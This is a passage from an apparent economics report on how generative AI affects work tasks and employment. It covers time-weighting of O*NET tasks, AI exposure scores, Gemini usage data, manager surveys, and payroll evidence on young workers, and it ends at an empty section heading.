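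Occupations had 29 tasks on average, and the three largest made up an average of 31% of an occupation's work. Bouquet and Sheffi also had a language model sort the tasks into routine and non-routine. Based on the tasks' shares of working time, about 37% of the work in their 2024 sample was routine. Tasks that AI could speed up only if it was built into other software accounted for 42% of the work but 51% of the pay, because workers in well-paid occupations do more of them.

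Bouquet and Sheffi argue that treating all tasks as equally long is a tolerable simplification, because their frequencies range from 1 to 2,080 a year, while they think one task is unlikely to take more than ten times as long as another. But the analyst's report took 60 times as long as an email. Long tasks also tend to be rarer, since nobody can do a five-hour task every hour. The method will therefore tend to overstate the share of time spent on short, frequent tasks, and Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that it may give too little weight to rare "deep work".

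They tested the assumption by recalculating the shares as if non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares account for 86% of the variation in the corrected ones if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. This test is fairly weak because it lengthens every non-routine task by the same factor. It would miss the difference in time between answering a client's question and writing a report, which are both non-routine.

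*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by Bouquet, Sheffi and others, already uses these shares to combine AI exposure scores for tasks into scores for occupations.

### Adding how long each task takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to estimate the missing durations. They first tried asking a language model for them outright, but the answers, multiplied by O*NET's frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. They then asked the model only which of two tasks takes longer, and calculated the rest in five steps:

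1. For each task, they took the average number of times a day from O*NET, as above.
2. They showed GPT-5.2 every pair of tasks in an occupation and asked which takes longer to do once, for a typical worker without generative AI. They discarded ties, "can't tell" answers and answers the model gave with a probability below 70%.
3. They turned the remaining answers into a ranking, using a voting rule that places tasks by how they fare in these one-on-one comparisons.
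4. They looked for durations that follow the ranking, with a minimum gap between neighboring tasks, and that fill a seven-hour day once multiplied by the frequencies. The eighth hour was for breaks and anything missing from O*NET's list. If several solutions existed, they chose the one with the largest difference between the longest and the shortest task.
5. If no solution existed, they dropped the ranking requirement for the shortest task, then for the next shortest, until one did. They had to do this for 64% of the 876 occupations.

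A ranking and a seven-hour day don't determine the durations by themselves. Take a job with only the analyst's two tasks, seven emails a day and a fifth of a report. The durations must satisfy

7 × email + 0.2 × report = 7 hours

Emails of 54 minutes and reports of 3.5 hours fit, with emails taking 90% of the time. Emails of 30 minutes and reports of 17.5 hours also fit, with emails taking 50%. Without a minimum gap, the rule in step 4 would give an email of zero minutes and a report of 35 hours.

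Real occupations have about 20 tasks each, and the minimum gaps between them rule out most such solutions. To see how much the durations could still vary, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for the most different set that met all the requirements. On average, it differed from the published set by about as much as moving one hour of a seven-hour day from one task to another. The precision also comes partly from the minimum gap, which the researchers chose without basing it on data about how long tasks take.

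The method also assumes that workers who do a task more often don't do it faster. Suppose one clerk takes ten three-minute calls a day and another takes five six-minute calls. Each spends 30 minutes on the phone, but multiplying the average number of calls (7.5) by the average length (4.5 minutes) gives about 34 minutes.

### How the estimates compare with workers' answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 86 people online from five occupations and kept the 52 who passed checks for attention and understanding, 10 or 11 per occupation. These workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, as the model had done, and could then correct the resulting ranking.

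The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the method's ranking and the workers' combined ranking was 0.50 for customer service representatives, 0.57 for software developers, 0.58 for lawyers, 0.61 for secretaries and 0.66 for human resources managers. A tau of 0.50 means the two rankings put about three quarters of the pairs in the same order, and 0.66 means about five sixths. All the values were statistically significant except the one for customer service representatives. Individual workers agreed with their own group's ranking about as well, with average taus of 0.46 to 0.67.

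The model's estimates seem roughly right about which office tasks take longer. But the workers never reported how many hours they spent on each task, so the time shares themselves remain untested. All five occupations are also office jobs, so they are a poor test of the estimates for massage therapists or forest workers.

The estimates also have a rank correlation of 0.55 with shares that Anthropic researchers got by asking a language model directly. The two sets of shares are not fully independent, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70% cut-off in step 2 partly to bring their results closer to the language model's.

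### What happens to AI exposure

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took existing judgments about which tasks language models could speed up and compared two ways of adding up the exposed tasks in each occupation. The common method counts them, giving "core" tasks twice the weight of the others. The second weights each task by its share of working time.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
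|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Massage therapists spend little of the day on their exposed tasks, which include writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to colleagues. Actuaries have many tasks that AI can do little with, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but these take little time compared with exposed tasks like analyzing statistics and calculating premiums.

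Weighting by time lowered exposure for most occupations and generally raised it for those at the top. It also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that left the list were clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. The new entries included actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers. The 25 least exposed occupations stayed the same.

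The 11 occupations that left the list are still highly exposed. Each has at least 60% of its working time exposed, and the figure for bookkeeping clerks went up. The 11 dropped out because the share needed to make the list rose from 73% to 87%.

The shift away from clerical work may also be partly an artifact of O*NET's top frequency category. A customer service representative who takes 60 five-minute calls spends five hours a day on them. The method counts only seven calls, and it can't assign a call a longer duration than the tasks ranked above it. It therefore probably understates the time spent on calls, claims and record updates, the same tasks whose weight it reduced.

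The results for several analytical occupations new to the list are also fragile because these occupations have only one or two exposed tasks, so their position depends on the method's estimate of how long those tasks take. If the model ranked one of those tasks too high, correcting the error could lower the occupation's score substantially.

Broader conclusions depend less on the weights. With either set, exposed occupations tend to be those that need a lot of reading and writing. Across 858 occupations, the correlation between exposure and reading comprehension was 0.78 with the old weights and 0.76 with the new ones.

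### Importance and core status as weights

Before these estimates existed, many researchers weighted tasks by importance. But an important task can be quick, like checking that a bank's vault balances. O*NET also lets workers decide for themselves what "importance" means.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with three of the alternatives by ranking the tasks within each occupation. The last column shows the average Kendall's tau among occupations where the correlation was statistically significant.

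| Weight | Occupations with a significant link, out of 876 | Average tau among them |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 504 | 0.47 |
| Importance × frequency, core tasks only | 575 | 0.61 |
| Frequency | 131 | −0.32 |

Core status, which depends on how many workers call a task relevant and how important they find it, explained only 1.3% of the variation in time spent on tasks. Core tasks took an average of 0.38 hours a day, compared with 0.25 for other tasks. Giving core tasks double weight is not far wrong on average, but it ignores nearly all the differences between individual tasks.

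Bouquet and Sheffi base their shares on frequency alone. If the durations of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are right, frequency is almost no guide to which tasks fill the day, and where the two are related, more frequent tasks mostly take up less of it. But those durations could be wrong too, so the disagreement doesn't show which method is better.

Bouquet and Sheffi tried to settle the choice of weights by looking at pay. With their time shares, pay was about 6% higher for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation concentrates on a few tasks. With importance weights it was about 4% lower, and with core status there was no clear link. They take this as a sign that their weights capture how people divide their work. It isn't strong evidence, because they write that concentration could in theory raise or lower pay, so neither higher nor lower pay would have counted against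 the weights.

In the same analysis, occupations paid 10 to 12% less for each additional standard deviation of routine work, under every set of weights.

### Asking workers for percentages

The American Time Use Survey records how people say they spend the whole day, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it doesn't divide paid work finely enough to identify tasks.

Stinebrickner, Stinebrickner and Sullivan (2017), in *Job Tasks, Time Allocation, and Wages*, used a survey that measured how much time workers spent on different tasks. It followed students who entered Berea College in Kentucky in 2000 and 2001, and asked them about their jobs every year after they graduated. The analysis covers 528 graduates for up to ten years each.

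The graduates divided their job among people, information and objects, in percentages totaling 100. They then divided their time in each category among four activities, from simple to demanding. For information, the two simple activities were entering data or typing, and gathering data or doing simple calculations. The two demanding ones were analyzing data and using analysis to make important decisions. Someone who put information at 50% and spent 40% of that time on the two demanding activities would spend 20% of all working time on high-skilled information tasks.

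On average, the graduates spent 51% of their time on people, 34% on information and 15% on objects. Low-skilled information tasks, the survey's closest match to routine office work, took up 17%. Their share rose slightly as careers advanced, from 15% in the first two years to 17% in the last two.

Because the answers are in percentages, Stinebrickner and colleagues could estimate how wages change with a given amount of time spent on a task. They compared each person's pay and tasks over the years, so lasting differences between people affect the results less than in a one-time survey. Spending an extra 10% of working time on high-skilled information tasks instead of low-skilled people tasks, in each of ten years, was associated with a wage about 22% higher in the tenth year. About 70% of the gain came from accumulated experience at the harder tasks. Some of the gain may reflect promotions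 that brought both new duties and a raise.

This approach needs no assumption about how long tasks take, but it depends on people being able to recall a year's work and divide it into percentages. The Berea graduates had unusual practice at this, since earlier rounds of the survey had trained them to answer in percentages. The sample is also small and comes from one college.

The wording of the questions is also flawed. Workers report shares of their time for the four activities, but shares of their "responsibilities" when they divide the job into people, information and objects. A manager who spends two hours a week on hiring might well call it a fifth of their responsibilities.

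## Whether generative AI still targets routine work

Economists have long classified bookkeeping as routine and actuarial work as non-routine, yet AI language models could speed up tasks that take up most of the working day in both jobs. Whether a task is routine is therefore now a weak predictor of whether AI can help with it. It may still help predict which tasks people hand over to AI completely, but the evidence for that comes mostly from chat logs and managers' stated plans, and employment data have not settled the question.

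### Learning from examples instead of rules

Ordinary software needs written rules, but nobody can write them for finding a tumor on a scan, because radiologists recognize many tumors without being able to explain exactly how. A program that learns from examples doesn't need such rules. Developers give it thousands of scans that doctors have already labeled, and it predicts a label for each one. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the errors. Eventually the program can label new scans.

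Language models learn from text in a similar way. They first learn to predict the next word in an enormous number of documents, and they are then trained further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A model can draft a tactful refusal without anyone having defined tact, because its training text contains many refusals.

Such tasks remain non-routine but, as Frey and Osborne argued in 2013, the lack of written rules no longer prevents their automation. Training still requires examples that a computer can process and some way to tell good results from bad ones. Much office work meets both conditions, while calming a frightened patient or fixing a boiler in a cramped cellar leaves far fewer usable records.

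Generative AI also arrived after ordinary software had been taking over rule-based work for decades. The routine tasks that people still did in 2022 were probably the ones that were hard to automate because they involved many exceptions or incompatible computer systems. Much more non-routine than routine work remained for a new technology to affect.

Even so, a machine that can do a job's best-known task may not replace the people in it. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign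 off on reports. An aging population has also increased demand, so AI may still have saved labor despite the shortage.

### How well models do ordinary work tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade language models' output on tasks from the workers' own fields. The study covered 41 models and 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. The workers used a scale from 1 to 9, on which 7 or more meant a manager would accept the result without edits.

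Across all models, 60% of the results met that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Models have improved since then, so these figures understate what AI could do by late 2026.

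The predicted success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. If models could manage only simple procedures, they should fail at most tasks that take a person a whole day. This evidence is indirect, since a long task may consist of many routine steps. Legal tasks, a standard example of non-routine work, had the lowest success rate of any job family, but about half of the results were usable as delivered.

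Mertens and colleagues calculated the 60% only from tasks that GPT-4 judged a language model could speed up by at least 10%, which ruled out purely physical ones. A written example may also leave out some of what makes the real task hard, such as finding out what a client wants.

### The exposure scores of 2023

Eloundou and colleagues had to estimate exposure before there was much use to observe. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), human annotators and GPT-4 sorted O*NET tasks into three groups, using the standard of halving the time without losing quality:

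- Direct exposure: a chatbot alone could do this.
- Exposure through other software: a chatbot alone could not, but a program built on a language model could.
- No exposure: neither could.

Later researchers most often use the version of the score that counts each directly exposed task as 1 and each task in the second group as 0.5. An occupation with ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four are in the second group, would score (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 50%.

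Exposure was generally higher in better-paid occupations, and cognitive work was far more exposed than physical work. This reversed the usual forecast that clerks and machine operators were at risk while managers and professionals were safe. But routine office work was also exposed. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped the scored tasks into broader categories and found that information processing, common among financial and record clerks, was among the most exposed. A list of highly exposed jobs in slides by Chandar (2026), *AI and Labor Market Trends*, includes mathematicians as well as proofreaders, and Spitz-Oener classed correcting texts as routine.

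The scores can't show whether AI will affect these jobs in the same way, because *GPTs are GPTs* defines exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". A tool that halves the time a mathematician spends checking a proof counts the same as one that halves the time a proofreader needs for a day's work.

### What people use Gemini for at work

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) examines what people use AI for, based on about 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Automated classifiers removed identifying details, picked out the work-related interactions and matched them to O*NET tasks. A language model then sorted the tasks by type, counting a task as routine if structured instructions could fully specify it. This criterion is much closer to the economists' definition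 of routine work than any question about repetition or autonomy.

| Type of task | Share of O*NET's listed tasks | Share of work-related Gemini use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 35% | 65% |
| Routine cognitive | about 15% | about 21% |
| Interpersonal | 22% | 9% |
| Manual | 28% | 5% |

The routine cognitive figures are what remains after subtracting the other types. Routine and non-routine cognitive work each make up a larger share of Gemini use than of the task list, and manual work makes up a much smaller share, so the main divide in these data is between mental and physical work. The 29% of occupations in which no task reached the 25-user minimum also had more manual tasks than the others.

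The jump from 35% to 65% doesn't mean that AI is best at non-routine work. O*NET's list counts each task once, regardless of how many people do it. People in well-paid jobs also use Gemini more, and their jobs involve more analysis. Software developers and financial analysts, for instance, make up a much larger share of Gemini's work-related use than of US employment.

People in manual jobs use AI too, mostly to find things out. Car mechanics had more than ten thousand conversations about testing components, rewiring and inspecting parts for wear. Gemini can help them interpret test results, but they still have to do the rewiring themselves.

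Use within occupations was also limited. In the median occupation with any use, people had used Gemini for 21% of the listed tasks, and only 3% of occupations had use in at least three quarters of their tasks. Even these figures overstate how broadly people used it, because a task counted if it had just 25 users worldwide.

### What a chat log shows about intent

Iscenko and colleagues also classified Gemini conversations by what users wanted. A conversation counted as task automation if the user asked Gemini to do the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. The other categories were partial drafting, reviewing, developing ideas and looking up information. Task automation made up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, but more than a quarter of those about routine cognitive work.

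People were therefore at least two and a half times as likely to seek full automation when a task was routine. But they brought Gemini about three times as many non-routine cognitive tasks as routine ones. A rough calculation from the rounded figures suggests that people sought to automate a routine cognitive task in more than 5 of every 100 work conversations, and a non-routine one in fewer than 7. The number of attempts could be similar for both kinds of task, even though the rates differ a lot.

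A chat log shows what a user asked for, but not whether the answer was good, what the user did with it or how much work remained. Someone who asks for an outline, then a draft, then a shorter version may automate most of a report without making any request that counts as automation.

The log also doesn't record who would otherwise have done the work. A senior lawyer who asks for a summary of ten court decisions is using AI as an assistant, but if a junior lawyer used to write those summaries, the same conversation may replace several hours of the junior's work.

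The classification is also a problem, because the model labeled summaries of groups of similar conversations, and one group could include several intentions. The results depend heavily on definitions too. Anthropic's researchers, who use only two main categories, classed 45% of conversations with Claude as automation, according to Iscenko and colleagues. Claude's users may also differ from Gemini's, so the gap between the two companies' figures may not be due to definitions alone.

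The most important omission from the Google data is the paid version of Gemini that businesses build into their own software. A company that wanted AI to process every invoice would probably use that version rather than have an employee paste invoices into a chat. The data may therefore miss much of the automation that affects employment, especially of high-volume routine tasks.

### When managers would use AI instead of hiring a junior

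Hiring decisions bear more directly on displacement. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran an experiment within a regular business survey in Germany, with managers from 1,435 firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked each manager to imagine a long-term need for more capacity in tasks that entry-level employees typically do, and randomly assigned one of two descriptions.

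In one version, the tasks were "standardised, clearly structured", such as maintaining data or handling recurring customer questions. In the other, they required "professional judgement, contextual knowledge, and independent problem-solving", such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

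Managers' answers averaged 3.21 for standardized tasks and about 2.72 for complex ones. After adjusting for differences between firms and managers, Rost and Stephany estimate that complexity lowered answers by 0.54 points. Because managers were randomly assigned a description, the wording almost certainly caused the difference. But it explains only about 4% of the variation in answers, so managers disagreed mostly for other reasons. Managers whose firms already used two more of the six listed kinds of AI application gave answers about half a point higher, nearly as large a difference as that between standardized and complex tasks.

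The managers were saying what they would do in an imaginary situation. They didn't have to pay for the software, find an applicant or deal with the mistakes, and each could have had a different AI tool in mind. Some may have repeated the common belief that AI can't exercise judgment. The experiment shows which work managers say they would give to AI, which may differ from the work AI can do.

Rost and Stephany also asked managers, before they read the scenario, how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years.

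| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10% |

On balance, managers expected to hire fewer people at both entry and experienced levels, although the researchers had predicted that they would want more experienced staff to supervise AI. Firms with falling revenue were especially likely to expect AI to reduce entry-level hiring; 42% did, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Some of them may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

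### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that whether work is routine no longer indicates how exposed it is to generative AI. The 2023 scores, the worker evaluations and the large amount of non-routine work that people bring to Gemini support this reading. The other is that routineness still distinguishes work that AI replaces from work that it assists, as the Gemini users' intentions and the German managers' answers suggest.

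Both can be true, because the first is about what AI can do and the second is about how people use it. But they have different implications for employment. If it no longer matters at all how routine a task is, analysts exposed to AI should be as likely to lose work as exposed clerks. If AI still tends to replace people in routine tasks and assist them in others, the losses should fall mainly on people whose exposed tasks are routine.

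So far there has been no general fall in employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the US payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers at a fixed set of firms. They divided occupations into fifths by their 2023 exposure scores. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and about 6% overall.

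Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). More experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. Much of the earlier decline in routine employment also came from fewer people entering routine jobs.

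### Whether routine work explains the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to test whether the type of AI use mattered. In occupations with one standard deviation more automating use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more. Use that complemented workers had no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster in occupations with more such use.

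This fits the second reading, since the Google data suggest that people automate routine tasks more readily. But a task isn't necessarily routine because someone uses AI to automate it. A programmer who has AI write a whole program is automating a task that economists would usually call non-routine.

Another comparison suggests the opposite. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Work that relies on such knowledge isn't necessarily routine. Contract law is written down in great detail, for example, but nobody can write complete rules for advising a client. A language model can learn from the legal texts without those rules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured codified knowledge partly by mathematics, law and data analysis, and the 2003 study used mathematics to measure *non-routine*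 work. Slower growth in these occupations would therefore count against the idea that AI replaces people only in routine tasks. However, the pattern is weak, and it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

Older kinds of automation may also play a part. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers had degrees, employment of young people grew in the least exposed and shrank in the most exposed. Among those where more than 70% had degrees, it fell overall and exposure made less difference. The exposed occupations with few graduates probably include many clerical jobs, and some of those, like bank tellers, were shrinking long before ChatGPT.

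None of these comparisons tests the two readings directly. To do that, researchers would need to score occupations separately for AI exposure and routine content, then check whether employment fell more where exposed tasks were routine.

### The dispute over young workers

It is also uncertain how much of the 19% gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for doubt.

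Education is the most serious alternative explanation. In the main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced this relative decline to 9 points. If the pandemic left new graduates less prepared, for example, young workers' employment would fall more in exposed occupations even without AI, because those occupations employ more graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

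The gap had also started to change before ChatGPT was released. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, so a return to normal can't explain the remaining 17 or so.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large national government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample contains relatively few small firms, so it may miss young people hired by new businesses.

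Researchers elsewhere have reached mixed results. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations had fallen too, and firms that used AI intensively had not changed their total employment differently from others. Rost and Stephany summarize several studies that cast more doubt on the role of AI:

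- In US data, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened once they allowed for remote work.
- In Germany, Arntz and coauthors found no statistically significant link after allowing for remote work and the recession.
- Across 110 economies, Ando and coauthors found fewer job ads in exposed occupations, but no significantly larger drop for junior positions.

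In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that US unemployment in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly for recent graduates compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get an exposed job may take a different one and never become unemployed. In the payroll sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in more exposed ones.

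A fall in junior hiring would not by itself show that AI is taking over routine tasks. If AI makes each junior more productive, a firm may need fewer of them even for complex work. Experienced employees may also supervise AI instead of supervising juniors. The German experiment supports the idea that replacement depends on the task, but it doesn't rule out these other causes.

### Why an occupation's average can mislead

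Exposure scores and payroll records compare whole occupations, but people with the same job title can fare differently. Freund and Mann's model, like Autor and Handel's, assumes that workers can't drop any of their occupation's tasks. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the rest. Those who were best at the automated task lose their advantage, while those who were better at the other tasks gain.

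In an invented example, clerks spend half the day keeping records and half dealing with customers, and each clerk's pay is the average of what that clerk is worth at the two tasks. Software then takes over the record-keeping, so clerks spend the whole day with customers.

| Worker | Worth at records | Worth with customers | Clerk's pay before | Clerk's pay after | Pay in another job | What happens |
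|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $16 | $23 | $16 | $19 | Leaves, pay falls to $19 |
| B | $18 | $28 | $23 | $28 | $19 | Stays, pay rises to $28 |
| C | $8 | $32 | $20 | $32 | $24 | Becomes a clerk, pay rises to $32 |

Before the change, the clerks are A and B, who earn $23 on average. Afterwards, the clerks are B and C, who earn $30 on average. A researcher comparing the two averages would conclude that automation raised clerks' pay by 30%, although one of the two original clerks took a 17% pay cut.

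Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. They inferred people's skills from their pay and job choices in a long-running US survey, then simulated automating the tasks that the 2023 scores rank as most exposed. In the simulation, average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, largely because different people now held the jobs. Office workers who specialized in processing information left and lost pay. Those who were better with customers or at coordinating work gained, and people who moved into the transformed jobs gained most.

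These results are simulated. The model also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out the fall in pay that could follow if AI made office services much cheaper. It focuses on earnings and barely covers people who can't find work.

The model implies that workers who specialize in the routine part of an exposed office job can lose while colleagues in the same job gain. Payroll records can't confirm this because they list job titles and salaries but not how each worker spends the day.

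## What workers say AI has done to their tasks and jobs

Workers can report which tasks they do, what AI does in those tasks, why a job ended, and what will happen to their job. They know the first two from daily experience, although they may not notice AI inside other software. It is harder for them to know why a job ended, because that depends on what the employer would have done without AI. They can only forecast what will happen to their job, and few know their employer's plans.

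Five recent surveys asked workers directly about AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked AI use to detailed tasks. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers work that people used to hand to someone else. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) asked about lost jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) asked workers to estimate their own risk. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) asked how far AI could automate particular tasks. The table paraphrases the main questions.

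| Survey | Date | Who answered | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | August 2025 to May 2026, four waves | About 14,000 US workers aged 18 to 64, from an online panel | Which of your tasks do you regularly use generative AI for? |
| Epoch AI | July 10–19, 2026 | 1,106 employed US adults, from a panel recruited through random addresses | Does AI now do all or nearly all of a task you or your team used to hand to a coworker or contractor? |
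| Dixon | July 30 to August 4, 2026 | 1,250 employed US adults, from YouGov's online panel | Have you lost a job due to AI since 2023? |
| Hartley and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2026, six waves | 25,146 people in the US, from the survey company Dynata | How likely are you to lose your job to generative AI within two years? |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Published May 2025 | 1,640 employed people in Poland, from an online panel | How far could AI automate this task, from 0 to 100? |

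### Which tasks people use AI for

O*NET has about 2,000 standardized work activities, too many to show in a survey, so Bick and colleagues first asked for each worker's occupation and then showed the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for it. Workers picked the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly use generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers who do it that use AI for it.

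By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues call this use "widespread but shallow". Over the four survey waves, more than 80% of occupations and 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a rate above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

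The task a worker does explains only about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Also accounting for lasting differences between individuals raises this to 44%. Age, sex, race and education explain little of those differences. Some of them may reflect how people answer surveys, since someone who ticks boxes freely will seem to use AI for more tasks than they do.

Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the reason, because people who learn to use AI for one task can then try it on others. Among current users, those who had used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than those who had not, though early users may be more enthusiastic. In a stricter test, workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones that many people use AI for. This supports the explanation, as long as enthusiasts don't seek out jobs with such tasks.

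### How well exposure scores predict use

The survey also tests exposure scores against workers' adoption rates. The table shows how much of the variation in those rates each score explains.

| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 score, tasks a chatbot alone could speed up | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| 2023 score, tasks needing other software count half | 40% | 34% |
| 2023 score, tasks needing other software count fully | 50% | 44% |
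| Felten and coauthors' 2021 index | 53% | – |

The better scores are therefore useful for ranking occupations, but they are weak predictors of whether an individual worker uses AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether workers use AI at all, and the two best scores explain only 8 to 9%.

Clerical workers use AI at a much lower rate than one would expect from their occupations' 2023 exposure scores, which give full weight to tasks that need other software.

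| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, standardized procedures and limited technical skills keep clerical workers from using AI more, while people with more freedom in their jobs find more uses for it. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, so the figures for individual occupations are rough, but the gap appears in many clerical jobs.

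The adoption rate misses AI that employers use instead of workers, so low use among clerks doesn't mean that AI has little effect on clerical work. If a company has a chatbot answer its phones, the remaining receptionists may never use it. Anyone the company laid off will appear in the survey under a new occupation or as unemployed.

### Why chat logs give a different picture

A chat log contains no information about people who don't use AI, so it can't show adoption rates. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

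chats = workers who do the task × share of them who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose 1,000 people write reports and 10% of them use AI, with five chats each. Another 100 people design websites and 60% of them use AI, with two chats each. A log of these chats will contain 500 about reports and 120 about websites, even though the website designers are six times as likely to use AI.

Chats are also hard to classify because the software that sorts them usually has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data, O*NET would count this as part of researching a topic, but the software may label it data analysis. The software put more than 15% of ChatGPT messages under editing written materials, an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Far more people than that edit text, but O*NET usually treats editing as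 part of a larger task, such as preparing a report.

The ten largest tasks made up 46 to 61% of use in the logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, but 22% in the survey. The survey's task shares correlated only weakly with those from the logs (0.10 to 0.34), and the logs' shares correlated about as weakly with one another (0.08 to 0.38). Google's Gemini data may have the same problem, but Google has not published the task-level figures needed to check.

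Bick and colleagues conclude that chat logs probably give inaccurate estimates of AI use by occupation. This weakens the payroll study's finding that young people's employment fell more in occupations where Claude users automated tasks. However, the survey can also miss some AI use. For example, a nurse who uses AI only to edit emails can't report it if editing isn't among the ten activities shown.

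### Work that used to go to someone else

Chat logs also can't show who would have done the work without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling firm Ipsos asked workers about this for ten common office tasks. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. The most common was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of all respondents, followed by reading documents (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%).

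Workers should know whether they have stopped giving a task to someone else. They are less likely to know what happened to the person who used to do it. That person may have lost a client or moved on to other work. The 20% is also a share of workers, not of work. Someone who no longer asks a colleague to summarize one report a month counts the same as someone who stopped hiring a data analyst, and several members of one team can report the same change. The figure therefore can't be converted into a number of jobs lost.

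Respondents said AI mostly helped with their own tasks. It did most or all of the work for 10% of people who design computer systems or software, and for under 7% on every other task. The second figure is below the 7.1% who said AI had taken over data analysis they once handed off, so those respondents were probably thinking of a colleague's part of the analysis rather than their own.

AI didn't always save time. Workers reported that tasks took less time in 37% of cases where AI did part of the work and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

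### Why a job ended

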